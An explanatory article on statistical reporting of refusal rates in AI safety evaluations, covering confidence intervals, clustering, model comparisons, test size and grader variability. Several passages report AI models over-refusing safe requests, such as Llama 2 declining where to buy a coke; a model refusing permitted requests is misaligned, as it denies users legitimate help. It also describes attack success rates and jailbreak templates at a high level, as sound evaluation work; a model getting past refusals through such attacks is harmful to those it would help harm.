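# Reporting uncertainty and robustness alongside refusal rates in AI safety evaluations

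## What a refusal rate measures and why it varies

A refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that an AI model declines. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse requests for help with things like fraud, weapons and harassment, then test how well the training worked. Developers publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests at release. Refusal rates also appear in academic benchmarks, which rank many models on the same test. Both often summarize a model's results as a single percentage.

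A model's refusal rate can change if testers choose different requests, run the test again, change the wording or label the responses differently. Researchers disagree about how much of this variation to publish. Some want a margin of error on every rate, some also want reports of how the rate changes under other test conditions, and many benchmark designers prefer one number from a fixed procedure.

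### From requests to a percentage

Testers assemble a list of harmful prompts, send each one to the model, usually once, and save the response. A grader labels each response as a refusal or not. The grader can be a person, a program that looks for phrases like "I'm sorry", or a second language model with written instructions. The refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of prompts.

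For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) compiled ten requests for each of 44 topics, 440 in total, and took one response per request from each of 56 models. They trained a small language model on 2,640 human labels to sort the responses into refusals and fulfilments. OpenAI's GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of the requests, so its refusal rate was 70%.

The running example from here on is a hypothetical test with 500 prompts. The model refuses 475 of them, and the developer reports a refusal rate of 95%. The test's size is realistic but at the top of the usual range, since commonly used safety datasets typically contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, according to *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026). The refusal rate doesn't show what the other 25 responses contain, which could be anything from harmless evasions to complete instructions for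 a crime.

### Four related rates

A model can avoid doing harm without refusing. If a user asks for a dangerous crash diet, the model might suggest seeing a doctor, which neither refuses the request nor helps with the diet. The harmless response rate counts both refusals and such redirections as successes. Anthropic uses this measure in its September 2026 system card for the model Claude Fable 5.1, with harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages.

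The over-refusal rate comes from a different list, one of legitimate requests that merely sound risky, and gives the share that the model declines. The attack success rate comes from adversarial attempts, in which a person or a program has designed the prompt to get past the model's refusals. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

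Here y is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, x₁ to x_N are the attack prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's response to xᵢ, and c is the grader, which returns 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. As before, the rate is a count divided by a total. But the result depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. If 5% of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, an attacker with ten tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

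| Rate | Test requests | What the numerator counts | Result for a model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Harmful | Responses that decline | 100%, a perfect score |
| Harmless response rate | Harmful | Responses that do not help the harm | 100%, a perfect score |
| Attack success rate | Adversarial | Attempts that obtain harmful help | 0%, a perfect score |
| Over-refusal rate | Legitimate | Responses that decline | 100%, the worst possible score |

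Only the over-refusal rate exposes a model that refuses everything. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote in *XSTest* that such a model "would be perfectly harmless but also completely useless". Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), fully refused 38% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. One of the refused questions was where to buy a can of coke. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) compared 32 models in *OR-Bench* and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often models rejected toxic prompts and how often they rejected safe ones, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. In that generation of models, a high refusal rate partly reflected indiscriminate caution.

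Papers also use different names and denominators for their measures. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese safety questions, the refusal rate is the share of all responses that contain a refusal phrase, while the unsafe-response rate leaves out responses without a settled label, so the two rates cannot be added or subtracted. Xie and colleagues count every response that gives no real help, including gibberish, as a refusal. When they encoded requests in Morse code or a cipher, most models produced nonsense, so they appeared to refuse more. Under the definitions in the table, their measure is closer to a harmless response rate.

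### Where the 95% could have come out differently

The prompts are the most obvious source of variation. The 500 on the list are a small selection of the harmful requests people could send, and another 500 chosen by the same rules might have produced 468 refusals, or 482. The refusal rate also depends on the mix of topics. Across the 56 models in SORRY-Bench, average fulfilment was only about 9% to 11% for harassment, sexual crimes and crimes involving children, whereas most models readily gave legal advice. Almost any model would therefore have a high refusal rate on a list with many harassment prompts.

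A refusal rate can vary between runs because language models choose their words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of fairly small models, reports that the label of a single response matched the label from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at the lowest temperature and 90.3% at a temperature of 1. Changes in individual labels can cancel out in the refusal rate. If a second run of the 500-prompt test turns six refusals into answers and six answers into refusals, the rate is still 95%, although 12 prompts have changed label. The flip rate, the share of prompts whose label changes at least once across runs or settings, is then 2.4%.

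Refusal rates also depend on how a request is phrased and what context comes with it. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) points out that an overall rate does not show when a model accepts one phrasing of a harmless request and rejects a close paraphrase. System prompts have large effects too. Claude Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% with the one that Anthropic uses on its consumer site, so the share of harmful responses fell to less than a tenth of what it had been. The over-refusal rate rose from 0% to 0.34%, so the old trade-off between harmful responses and over-refusal persists on a much smaller scale. Other models can be far more sensitive to framing. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biological research prompts, rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points across four framings for Anthropic's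 models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others, though on only 36 prompts.

Finally, the refusal rate depends on how the grader classifies responses. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model declined to name a drug dose for injection but then described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and flagged responses of this kind, though many of them discouraged drug use. A more lenient grader could have passed them. If a strict grader had relabelled ten of the 475 refusals in the running example, the rate would have been 93%. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports near-perfect agreement between graders on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.990) but weak agreement on whether models had helped with harmful requests (0.356). Results can also depend on the instructions given to a model grader, which *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration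 Choices?* (2026) examines. Even with the same instructions, a grader may judge the same response differently when rerun. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which concerns a benchmark of general answer quality, rerunning the same grader on the same responses moved the total by about one point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts.

### Repeating a test and changing it

*EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), distinguishes repeatability from robustness. Running the same prompt template again tests repeatability, while changing the instructions, the conversation history or the text-generation settings tests whether the measuring procedure is robust. A test can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model that gives identical responses on Monday and Tuesday may respond quite differently once an operator adds a system prompt.

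Repeatability concerns how much the refusal rate varies when testers repeat the same test. For example, if they run the same 500 prompts five times with the same settings, and the model refuses 473, 475, 478, 474 and 475 of them, the rate ranges from 94.6% to 95.6%. That spread reflects chance in the model's responses and, if the grader is also a model, in the labels.

A 95% confidence interval uses the tested prompts to estimate a range for the refusal rate across all the requests of interest. The method that produces the range covers the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. For 475 refusals out of 500, the interval runs from roughly 93% to 97%, provided that the prompts resemble a random sample of those requests. It would be about as wide if the model gave identical responses in every run, because a new sample of prompts could still contain more or fewer hard cases. With one response per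 prompt, the interval already includes random variation in the responses, so adding a separate allowance for variance between runs would count that variation twice.

NIST, the US government's measurement agency, formalises part of this in its 2026 report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. It separates "benchmark accuracy", or performance on a fixed list of questions, from "generalized accuracy", or performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the intervals for generalized accuracy must also account for how the questions were selected. NIST studied question-answering tests, but the same reasoning applies to refusals. A result of 475 out of 500 is exact for one run on one list, but it is only an estimate of how often the model refuses harmful requests in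 general.

Framing sensitivity is how much a refusal rate changes when the wording, context or system prompt changes but the underlying request stays the same. Suppose the model refuses 95% of the 500 requests when they are sent alone, 98% with the developer's system prompt and 88% when each request is presented as research for a novel. The swing, the highest rate minus the lowest, is ten percentage points. A confidence interval around the original 95% does not measure that swing, and adding more prompts would only narrow the interval for that one setup.

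Ulurmak and Kurban's evidence on prompt format comes from tests of accuracy, and they treat the extension to safety as a concern to check. The results from RefusalBench and Anthropic do show the effect in safety tests, but its size varies so much between models that no standard correction could replace measuring it.

### The benchmarks behind the single percentage

The common refusal tests date from 2023 and 2024, starting with XSTest in August 2023. Its creators wrote 250 safe prompts by hand and added 200 unsafe counterparts, often by changing only a few words, such as "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Three of them labelled the responses. They also published results for Llama 2 with and without its system prompt, and Meta dropped the prompt in the face of this and other criticism.

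HarmBench followed in February 2024 with 510 harmful behaviours. Mazeika and colleagues had found at least nine different test setups in earlier work on automated attacks, which made results from different papers impossible to compare. One overlooked detail, the length at which testers cut off the model's response, could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixed this length at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the models generate text without random choice.

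By May 2024, when OR-Bench appeared, newer models answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts. Cui and colleagues therefore automated the writing of new prompts. One language model rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones that still sounded risky, and three others voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, and the team added 600 toxic ones to identify models that answer everything.

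SORRY-Bench, from June 2024, aimed to balance topics better than earlier datasets, which had tested fraud about three times as often as self-harm. It also included 20 rewordings of every request, including slang, misspellings and translations. Technical vocabulary alone raised fulfilment by 8 to 19 percentage points in all eight models that Xie and colleagues tested with the rewordings. Computing costs kept them from testing the rewordings on the other models, so the ranking of all 56 models uses a single wording of each request.

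### Three positions

Researchers disagree about what a published refusal rate should include. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a model evaluation as a statistical experiment, which implies that every published rate needs a confidence interval. Beyer and colleagues support Miller's call but trace noise and bias to every stage of a safety test, from the choice of prompts to the grader. Their analysis is the basis for a second position, that a report should also show how the rate changes with the setup. Many benchmark designers hold a third position and would rather fix the setup for everyone and publish one comparable number. HarmBench, for example, standardises response length because length affects the results. A benchmark with a fixed setup can still report a confidence interval.

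## The case for a confidence interval on every published rate

Other sciences publish experimental results with an estimate of their error, and Miller wants the same for AI evaluations. AI developers have more often published only the scores, with the highest in bold. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a review in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 overview, concludes that the statistical tools already exist but researchers have adopted them unevenly.

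Miller treats a test's prompts as random draws from an unseen, infinitely large "super-population" of prompts that could have been on the test, and the published rate as an estimate of the model's average over that population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, explains that conclusions about this average should generally still hold if someone writes a new test with the same spread of difficulty.

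People write the harmful prompts used in safety tests rather than drawing them at random, and these prompts may be blunter or stranger than what real users send. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three things a safety test needs before anyone can infer a model's behaviour in use: enough prompts, prompts that represent real use, and evidence that good results extend beyond the prompts tested. A confidence interval addresses only the number of prompts. It shows how far chance alone could have moved the rate, so the total uncertainty is usually larger.

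### The standard error of a refusal rate

Score each response 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability that the model refuses a randomly drawn prompt. The average score is p. A refusal lies 1 − p above that average and happens with probability p, while any other response lies p below it and happens with probability 1 − p. The variance of one score, the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

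$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Variances of independent scores add up, so the total number of refusals in n prompts has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root. Since testers don't know p, they substitute the observed rate p̂:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For 475 refusals out of 500, the standard error is the square root of 0.95 × 0.05 / 500, or about 0.97 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The simple 95% confidence interval is therefore the observed refusal rate of 95% plus or minus 1.9 points, or 93.1% to 96.9%.

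The interval narrows slowly as the number of prompts grows, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of n. At the same refusal rate, the interval would run from 90.7% to 99.3% with 100 prompts and from 94.0% to 96.0% with 2,000. The second interval is half as wide as the one in the running example, but it requires four times as many prompts.

Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses beneath each score, together with the number of questions. Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, accepts publishing standard errors but objects to drawing them as error bars. His main complaint in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* is that readers tend to assume the bar almost certainly covers the true value, when a bar extending one standard error in each direction does so only about 68% of the time. He also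 complains about labelling. When AI companies' charts have error bars at all, the bars almost always show standard errors, and most charts don't label them clearly. The only report Arawjo had come across with labelled 95% intervals was from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

These charts mostly show capability scores, but the ambiguity would be just as much of a problem in a safety report. A developer who writes "95% ± 1" could mean one standard error, which takes about 500 prompts, or a 95% interval, which takes about 1,800. Arawjo proposes a labelled 95% interval as the default, ideally drawn so that the colour fades out towards the 99% and 99.9% limits, because readers tend to treat the end of a solid bar as a sharp cutoff.

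### Scores near 100%

The simple interval works badly for rates near 0% or 100%, where many safety scores now lie. If a model refuses all 500 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 500 refusals can't prove that the model never fails.

A better bound is easy to derive. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

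$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of n prompts produces a given outcome, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 500 prompts, the bound is 0.6%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule for operations that have not yet led to a particular complication, provided there have been more than 30 patients. The rule puts the whole 5% error on one side. An exact two-sided interval allows only 2.5% there and gives an upper bound of 0.74% for 500 prompts, so a report should state which convention it follows.

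A test with no harmful responses is weaker evidence about rare harms than about common ones. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. If a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, zero harmful responses would shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.3. A 100% refusal rate on a test of this size is therefore good evidence that failures are not common, but very weak evidence about whether they happen once in 1,000 requests or once in 2,000.

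For results between these extremes, the usual replacement for the simple interval is the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927. The simple method estimates the standard error from the observed rate. Wilson's method instead goes through every possible true rate p, works out the standard error that this p would imply, and keeps p if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the limits gives, with z = 1.96,

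$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Refusals out of 500 | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 475 (95%) | 93.1% to 96.9% | 92.7% to 96.6% |
| 495 (99%) | 98.1% to 99.9% | 97.7% to 99.6% |
| 499 (99.8%) | 99.4% to 100.2% | 98.9% to 99.96% |
| 500 (100%) | 100% to 100% | 99.2% to 100% |

The method of calculating the interval hardly matters when the refusal rate is 95%, but at 99.8% the simple interval extends above 100%. Its lower limit is also too high by half a percentage point, which is more than the model's observed failure rate of 0.2%.

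Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the methods by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100%, generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller datasets. Wilson intervals came close to 95% at every size.

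That simulation averages over all possible success rates, most of them far from 100%, so it understates the problem for safety tests. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1% and testers repeatedly draw 500 prompts. Calculating the result for every possible number of failures shows that the simple interval covers the true rate in about 87% of tests, while Wilson's covers it in about 96%. The simple method mostly goes wrong when a test happens to find only one or two failures, which makes the estimated failure rate too low and the interval too narrow. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern, with the simple interval performing worst for small samples and high rates.

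Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating every possible true refusal rate as equally likely. After y refusals in n prompts, the updated probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + y and 1 + n − y, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. For 475 refusals in 500 prompts, the two intervals are practically the same.

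They advise against the bootstrap, a popular technique that estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results. If the results contain no failures, no resample can contain one, so the bootstrap also gives an interval of zero width. Arawjo's simulations led to a similar warning for tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, uses Wilson intervals for yes-or-no scores and reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items.

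Error bars are still worth reporting. Miller's formulas are for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that they work well with thousands. Bowyer and colleagues don't say how large a test must be for the simple method to be safe, because that depends on the data, but they argue that the better methods are just as easy to apply. Their argument seems right for refusal rates, because a developer can't know before a test whether the model will fail 25 times or never, and the Wilson interval is adequate in both cases.

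### Related prompts

All of these intervals treat each prompt as an independent draw, but safety tests often contain groups of related prompts, such as translations of one request or many requests in the same jailbreak template (a wrapper text intended to get past a model's refusals). A model that refuses a request in English will probably refuse it in French too, so the French version adds less information than a new request would.

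Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists use for data such as pupils from the same school:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i\in g}(x_i-\bar x)\Big)^2}$$

xᵢ is the score on prompt i, x̄ is the overall average, and g is a group of related prompts. For each group, the formula adds up the differences between the scores and the average, then squares the sum. If scores in a group tend to be high or low together, these sums are large and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the differences partly cancel and the result is close to the simple standard error.

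Correcting for clustering can make the standard error much larger. Miller calculated clustered and simple standard errors for Anthropic models on three question-answering tests. On DROP, where 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

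When every group has m prompts and any two scores within a group have correlation ρ, the correction reduces to a formula that survey statisticians call the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose the developer in the running example translates each of the 500 requests into six more languages, making 3,500 prompts in groups of seven, and the refusal rate stays at 95%. The simple formula gives a standard error of 0.37 points. If the correlation within groups is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4, and the true standard error is twice as large, at 0.74 points. The 3,500 prompts therefore give the same precision as 875 independent ones. The standard error is still lower than the 0.97 points for the original 500 requests, but the improvement is much smaller than the simple formula suggests.

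The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. Miller's ratio for MGSM implies about 0.28, which would raise the standard error for seven languages by 64% instead of doubling it. But refusals may not be as correlated across languages as answers to maths problems are, or may be more so, so developers would have to calculate the correlation from their own results.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used a maths benchmark built from templates to measure how much grouping matters. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. Simple confidence intervals were equally wide in both cases, so their coverage fell from 99% to 54%. An adversarial test with ten jailbreak templates and 50 requests in each has a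 similar structure, though the correlation within templates may differ. In Qiu's other main example, programming tasks from 12 software projects, typically only about 3% of the variance lay between projects.

Correcting for clusters after the test is also unreliable when there are few clusters. A bootstrap that resampled whole templates reached only 85% coverage with ten templates, because ten groups provide little information about how groups differ. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from separate pilot data and widened the simple intervals accordingly, which brought coverage to 93–98% for single-attempt scores. Developers that test one model after another could use their previous results as the pilot data.

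Prompts that share a topic need the clustering correction only if the test designer could just as well have drawn different topics. SORRY-Bench fixes its topics and the number of requests in each, so a repeat of the test under the same rules would have the same mix. Qiu tested a comparable case with maths problems sorted by subject and difficulty. The simple intervals covered the true score 58% of the time when the mix changed from draw to draw, and 99% of the time when it stayed fixed.

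### Comparing two models

Readers often want to know whether a new model refuses more than its predecessor. Say that the old model refuses 475 of the 500 prompts and the new one 485. The rates are 95% and 97%, and their standard errors are 0.97 and 0.76 points. If each model had received its own random set of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{0.97^2 + 0.76^2} \approx 1.24$$

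The 95% interval for the two-point improvement would then run from −0.4 to 4.4 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

But both models received the same prompts, and a prompt that gets past one model is more likely to get past the other. Suppose 12 prompts get past both models, 13 get past only the old one and 3 get past only the new one. Miller's paired method calculates the difference for each prompt first and then takes the standard error of those differences. The 12 shared failures and the 472 shared refusals count as zero, so the difference between the models comes from the other 16 prompts. The standard error falls to 0.80 points, and the interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points, which excludes zero.

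Pairing helps whenever the same prompts tend to be hard for both models. In this example their scores have a correlation of 0.6. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks, and calls the gain in precision "free" because it needs no additional data. But the calculation requires the results for each prompt, so a reader who has only the two published rates and their intervals cannot do it. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the differences, with standard errors, intervals and correlations.

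Comparing separate intervals by eye is a poor substitute for testing the paired difference. The intervals for 95% and 97% overlap in this example, yet the paired difference is statistically significant. Even without pairing, Arawjo notes, two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the models were equal.

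Comparing many models creates the opposite danger of finding differences that don't exist. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the usual 5% threshold produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. Dividing the threshold by the number of pairs, known as the Bonferroni correction, reduced this to 4%. With real results from six small models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs seemed to differ before the correction and three after it. A ranking of 56 models, like SORRY-Bench's, involves 1,540 pairs. If all the models were equally safe, about 77 pairs would appear to differ at the uncorrected 5% threshold.

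### How many prompts a test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. Miller recommends calculating it before running an evaluation. To detect a difference δ with 80% power at the 5% threshold, a paired test needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, v}{\delta^2}$$

independent prompts, where v is the variance of the difference on a single prompt. In Miller's example, v is 1/9 and the difference is three percentage points, which requires 969 questions. For the two models above, v is about 0.032, and detecting a two-point difference takes roughly 620 prompts. With 500, the chance of detecting it is about 71%.

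Improvements are harder to detect when failures are rare. Kaur considers a model whose harm rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, because safety reports most commonly claim this kind of halving. If each model receives its own set of prompts, a one-sided test needs about 3,679 prompts per model for 80% power. Eight existing test suites had between 14.9% and 59.3% power at that harm rate, so even the largest would miss the improvement about four times in ten. Testing both models on the same prompts would reduce the number needed, but is unlikely to bring it down to the 100 to 500 that safety datasets usually contain. A small test that finds no significant difference between two models therefore does not show that they are equally safe.

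### A fixed list or all similar requests

Some users only want to know how a model does on the specific items in the benchmark, so the interval they need should be narrower. NIST therefore asks evaluators to state whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy.

Two models can both have a 95% refusal rate on the 500 prompts for different reasons. The first always refuses the same 475 prompts and never refuses the other 25, while the second has a 95% chance of refusing any given prompt. If the same 500 prompts are run again, the first model's rate will not change, but the second's will vary with a standard error of 0.97 points. As estimates of the refusal rate for all similar requests, both models' rates have a standard error of 0.97 points after a single run, and testers cannot tell from that run which kind of model they have.

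Repeated runs do reveal it. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of prompts and a part from randomness in the responses. Averaging K responses per prompt divides the response part by K and leaves the prompt part unchanged. With ten responses per prompt, the second model's standard error would fall to 0.31 points, while the first model's would stay at 0.97. Counting the resulting 5,000 responses as 5,000 independent prompts would be a mistake, because the ten responses to each prompt form a cluster.

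Lowering the temperature also removes randomness from the responses, but Miller advises against doing so just to steady a score. It changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variance between questions. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across them. At a temperature of zero, the model gets every question right where that chance was above one half and every other question wrong, which triples the variance between questions.

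NIST recommends considering a more ambitious method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates both parts of the variance together. Applied to refusals, a basic version would be

$$\log\frac{p_{m,i}}{1-p_{m,i}} = \theta_m + b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

where the p on the left is the probability that model m refuses prompt i, θ is that model's general tendency to refuse, and b describes how readily models in general refuse that prompt. The method treats the values of b as random draws from a bell curve with variance σ², which is how the super-population enters the calculation. Further terms can represent topics, languages or templates. Mandujano Reyes shows that a simpler, linear version reproduces Miller's paired standard errors for two models and, if the correlation is the same in every cluster, the clustered ones too. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute,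 has developed a related Bayesian method called HiBayES for small test results with several layers of grouping.

NIST compared the methods on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The simple interval was valid for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, averaging several responses per question narrowed the intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further while giving similar estimates of the scores. The mixed model's extra precision depends on additional assumptions, such as question difficulty following a bell curve. Evaluators can partly check these assumptions against the data. Refusals may fit the bell curve poorly if a model refuses almost every prompt and consistently answers a few.

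The mixed model also shows where the variation comes from. On two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid, a set of models averaged about 83%. On the table task, the models did much better on some questions than on others but were fairly consistent on each one. The logic questions were more alike in difficulty, and the models answered each one less consistently. A developer who analyzed refusals the same way could tell whether a 5% failure rate comes from a few requests that reliably get through or from occasional failures across the whole list.

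## The case for also reporting how the rate changes with the test setup

A confidence interval is calculated for one wording of the requests and one grader, so even a precise refusal rate can depend on those choices. Some researchers therefore want reports to show how the rate changes when testers vary the setup.

### Noise at each stage of a test

Beyer and colleagues make this case by examining the stages of a safety test in order, from the dataset to automated attacks, response generation and grading. They focus mainly on adversarial testing, but ordinary refusal tests have all the same stages except the attacks.

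The datasets are small, and researchers often shrink them further. If 75 of 150 attempts succeed, the 95% interval for the attack success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Some of the papers that Beyer and colleagues cite used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, and many papers barely document how the prompts were chosen. Two papers can therefore report results on the same benchmark but use different prompts. The prompts can also be repetitive. One dataset has 20 that ask how to use cultural studies for some harmful end. Other prompts are ambiguous, such as questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. If a developer has decided to allow such questions, an answer isn't a failure of the model's training.

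Automated attacks also add noise, because their success depends on technical details that papers often leave out. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack against a small Llama model on 100 HarmBench prompts, changing only details such as the numerical precision of the model's weights and the template that formats the conversation. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt. With 100 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about four points, so chance could explain the smaller differences but not the drop to 47%. In a second experiment on an older Llama model, mishandling one invisible space character lowered the rate from 91% to 63%.

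Most robustness studies generate responses at a temperature of zero. Deployed chatbots normally run at higher temperatures, so a model that refuses in the test may sometimes comply in practice. The number of attempts also matters, because each extra response gives the grader another chance to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, there is a 45% chance that it will flag at least one of 60 harmless responses to the same request. A test that counts any flagged response as a successful attack would then wrongly record that the model failed.

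Beyer and colleagues had two popular graders label about 5.3 million responses from 25 models under ten attacks. One grader was consistently stricter about what counts as a successful attack, but the gap between the two varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. Because of this variation, switching graders could change which model looks safer.

They also show how this can affect a published comparison. A 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 was better than other leading models both at resisting harmful requests and at avoiding over-refusal. Beyer and colleagues estimated the underlying counts from a chart and compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the two public datasets:

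| Test | Grader | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 313 harmful prompts, share handled safely | Automated | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| The same 313 prompts | Human | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
| 250 safe prompts, share not over-refused | As published | 92.8% | 88.8% | 0.12 |

The difference in safety is highly significant with the automated grader but not statistically significant with human graders. A confidence interval around the automated results would not have revealed this dependence on the grader. The tests were unpaired, and paired tests might have been more sensitive. Beyer and colleagues add that the original paper's conclusions still hold because its larger internal datasets support them.

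Their recommendations follow the same stages. Benchmark makers should build larger datasets and offer a small official subset for quick experiments, but headline claims should use the full set. Researchers should document and standardise technical details, compare attacks at equal effort or equal success, and report over-refusal alongside safety. They should also sample several responses under realistic settings, use more than one grader, and check perhaps 100 labels by hand whenever they test a new kind of model or attack.

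Beyer and colleagues also present objections to their own position. Small tests take few resources, and 50 prompts can be enough to show a large effect. Research on image generation also advanced quickly even though its metrics matched human perception poorly. Both points support using noisy tests in research, where later work can correct a mistaken result. They are less convincing for the refusal rate in a system card, which readers use to judge a particular model at release.

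### Adding up the error

Generalizability theory, a branch of statistics from educational testing, offers a way to combine these sources of noise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes a test as one sample from a universe of items, judges and occasions that the tester could have used. If the sources of variation are independent, their variances add up. For a refusal rate, a simplified version is

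$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}+\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{W}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}}{G}$$

where n is the number of prompts, W the number of wordings and G the number of graders. The first term is the ordinary sampling error from the previous section. The other two describe how much the overall rate differs from one wording to another and from one grader to another. Neither contains n, so adding prompts cannot reduce them.

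In the running example, the sampling error is 0.97 points. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate has a standard deviation of 3 points between wordings and 4 points between graders. The total standard error is then the square root of 0.97² + 3² + 4², or about 5.1 points.

| Prompts | Wordings | Graders | Sampling error alone | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 points | 5.1 points |
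| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 points | 5.0 points |
| 500 | 3 | 1 | 0.97 points | 4.5 points |
| 500 | 1 | 3 | 0.97 points | 3.9 points |
| 500 | 3 | 3 | 0.97 points | 3.0 points |

Four times as many prompts would halve the published standard error but barely change the total. Two extra graders would help far more. (The totals only indicate scale. At a refusal rate of 95%, an interval of 1.96 × 5.1 points on each side would extend past 100%, so a real analysis would work with log-odds, as NIST's mixed model does.)

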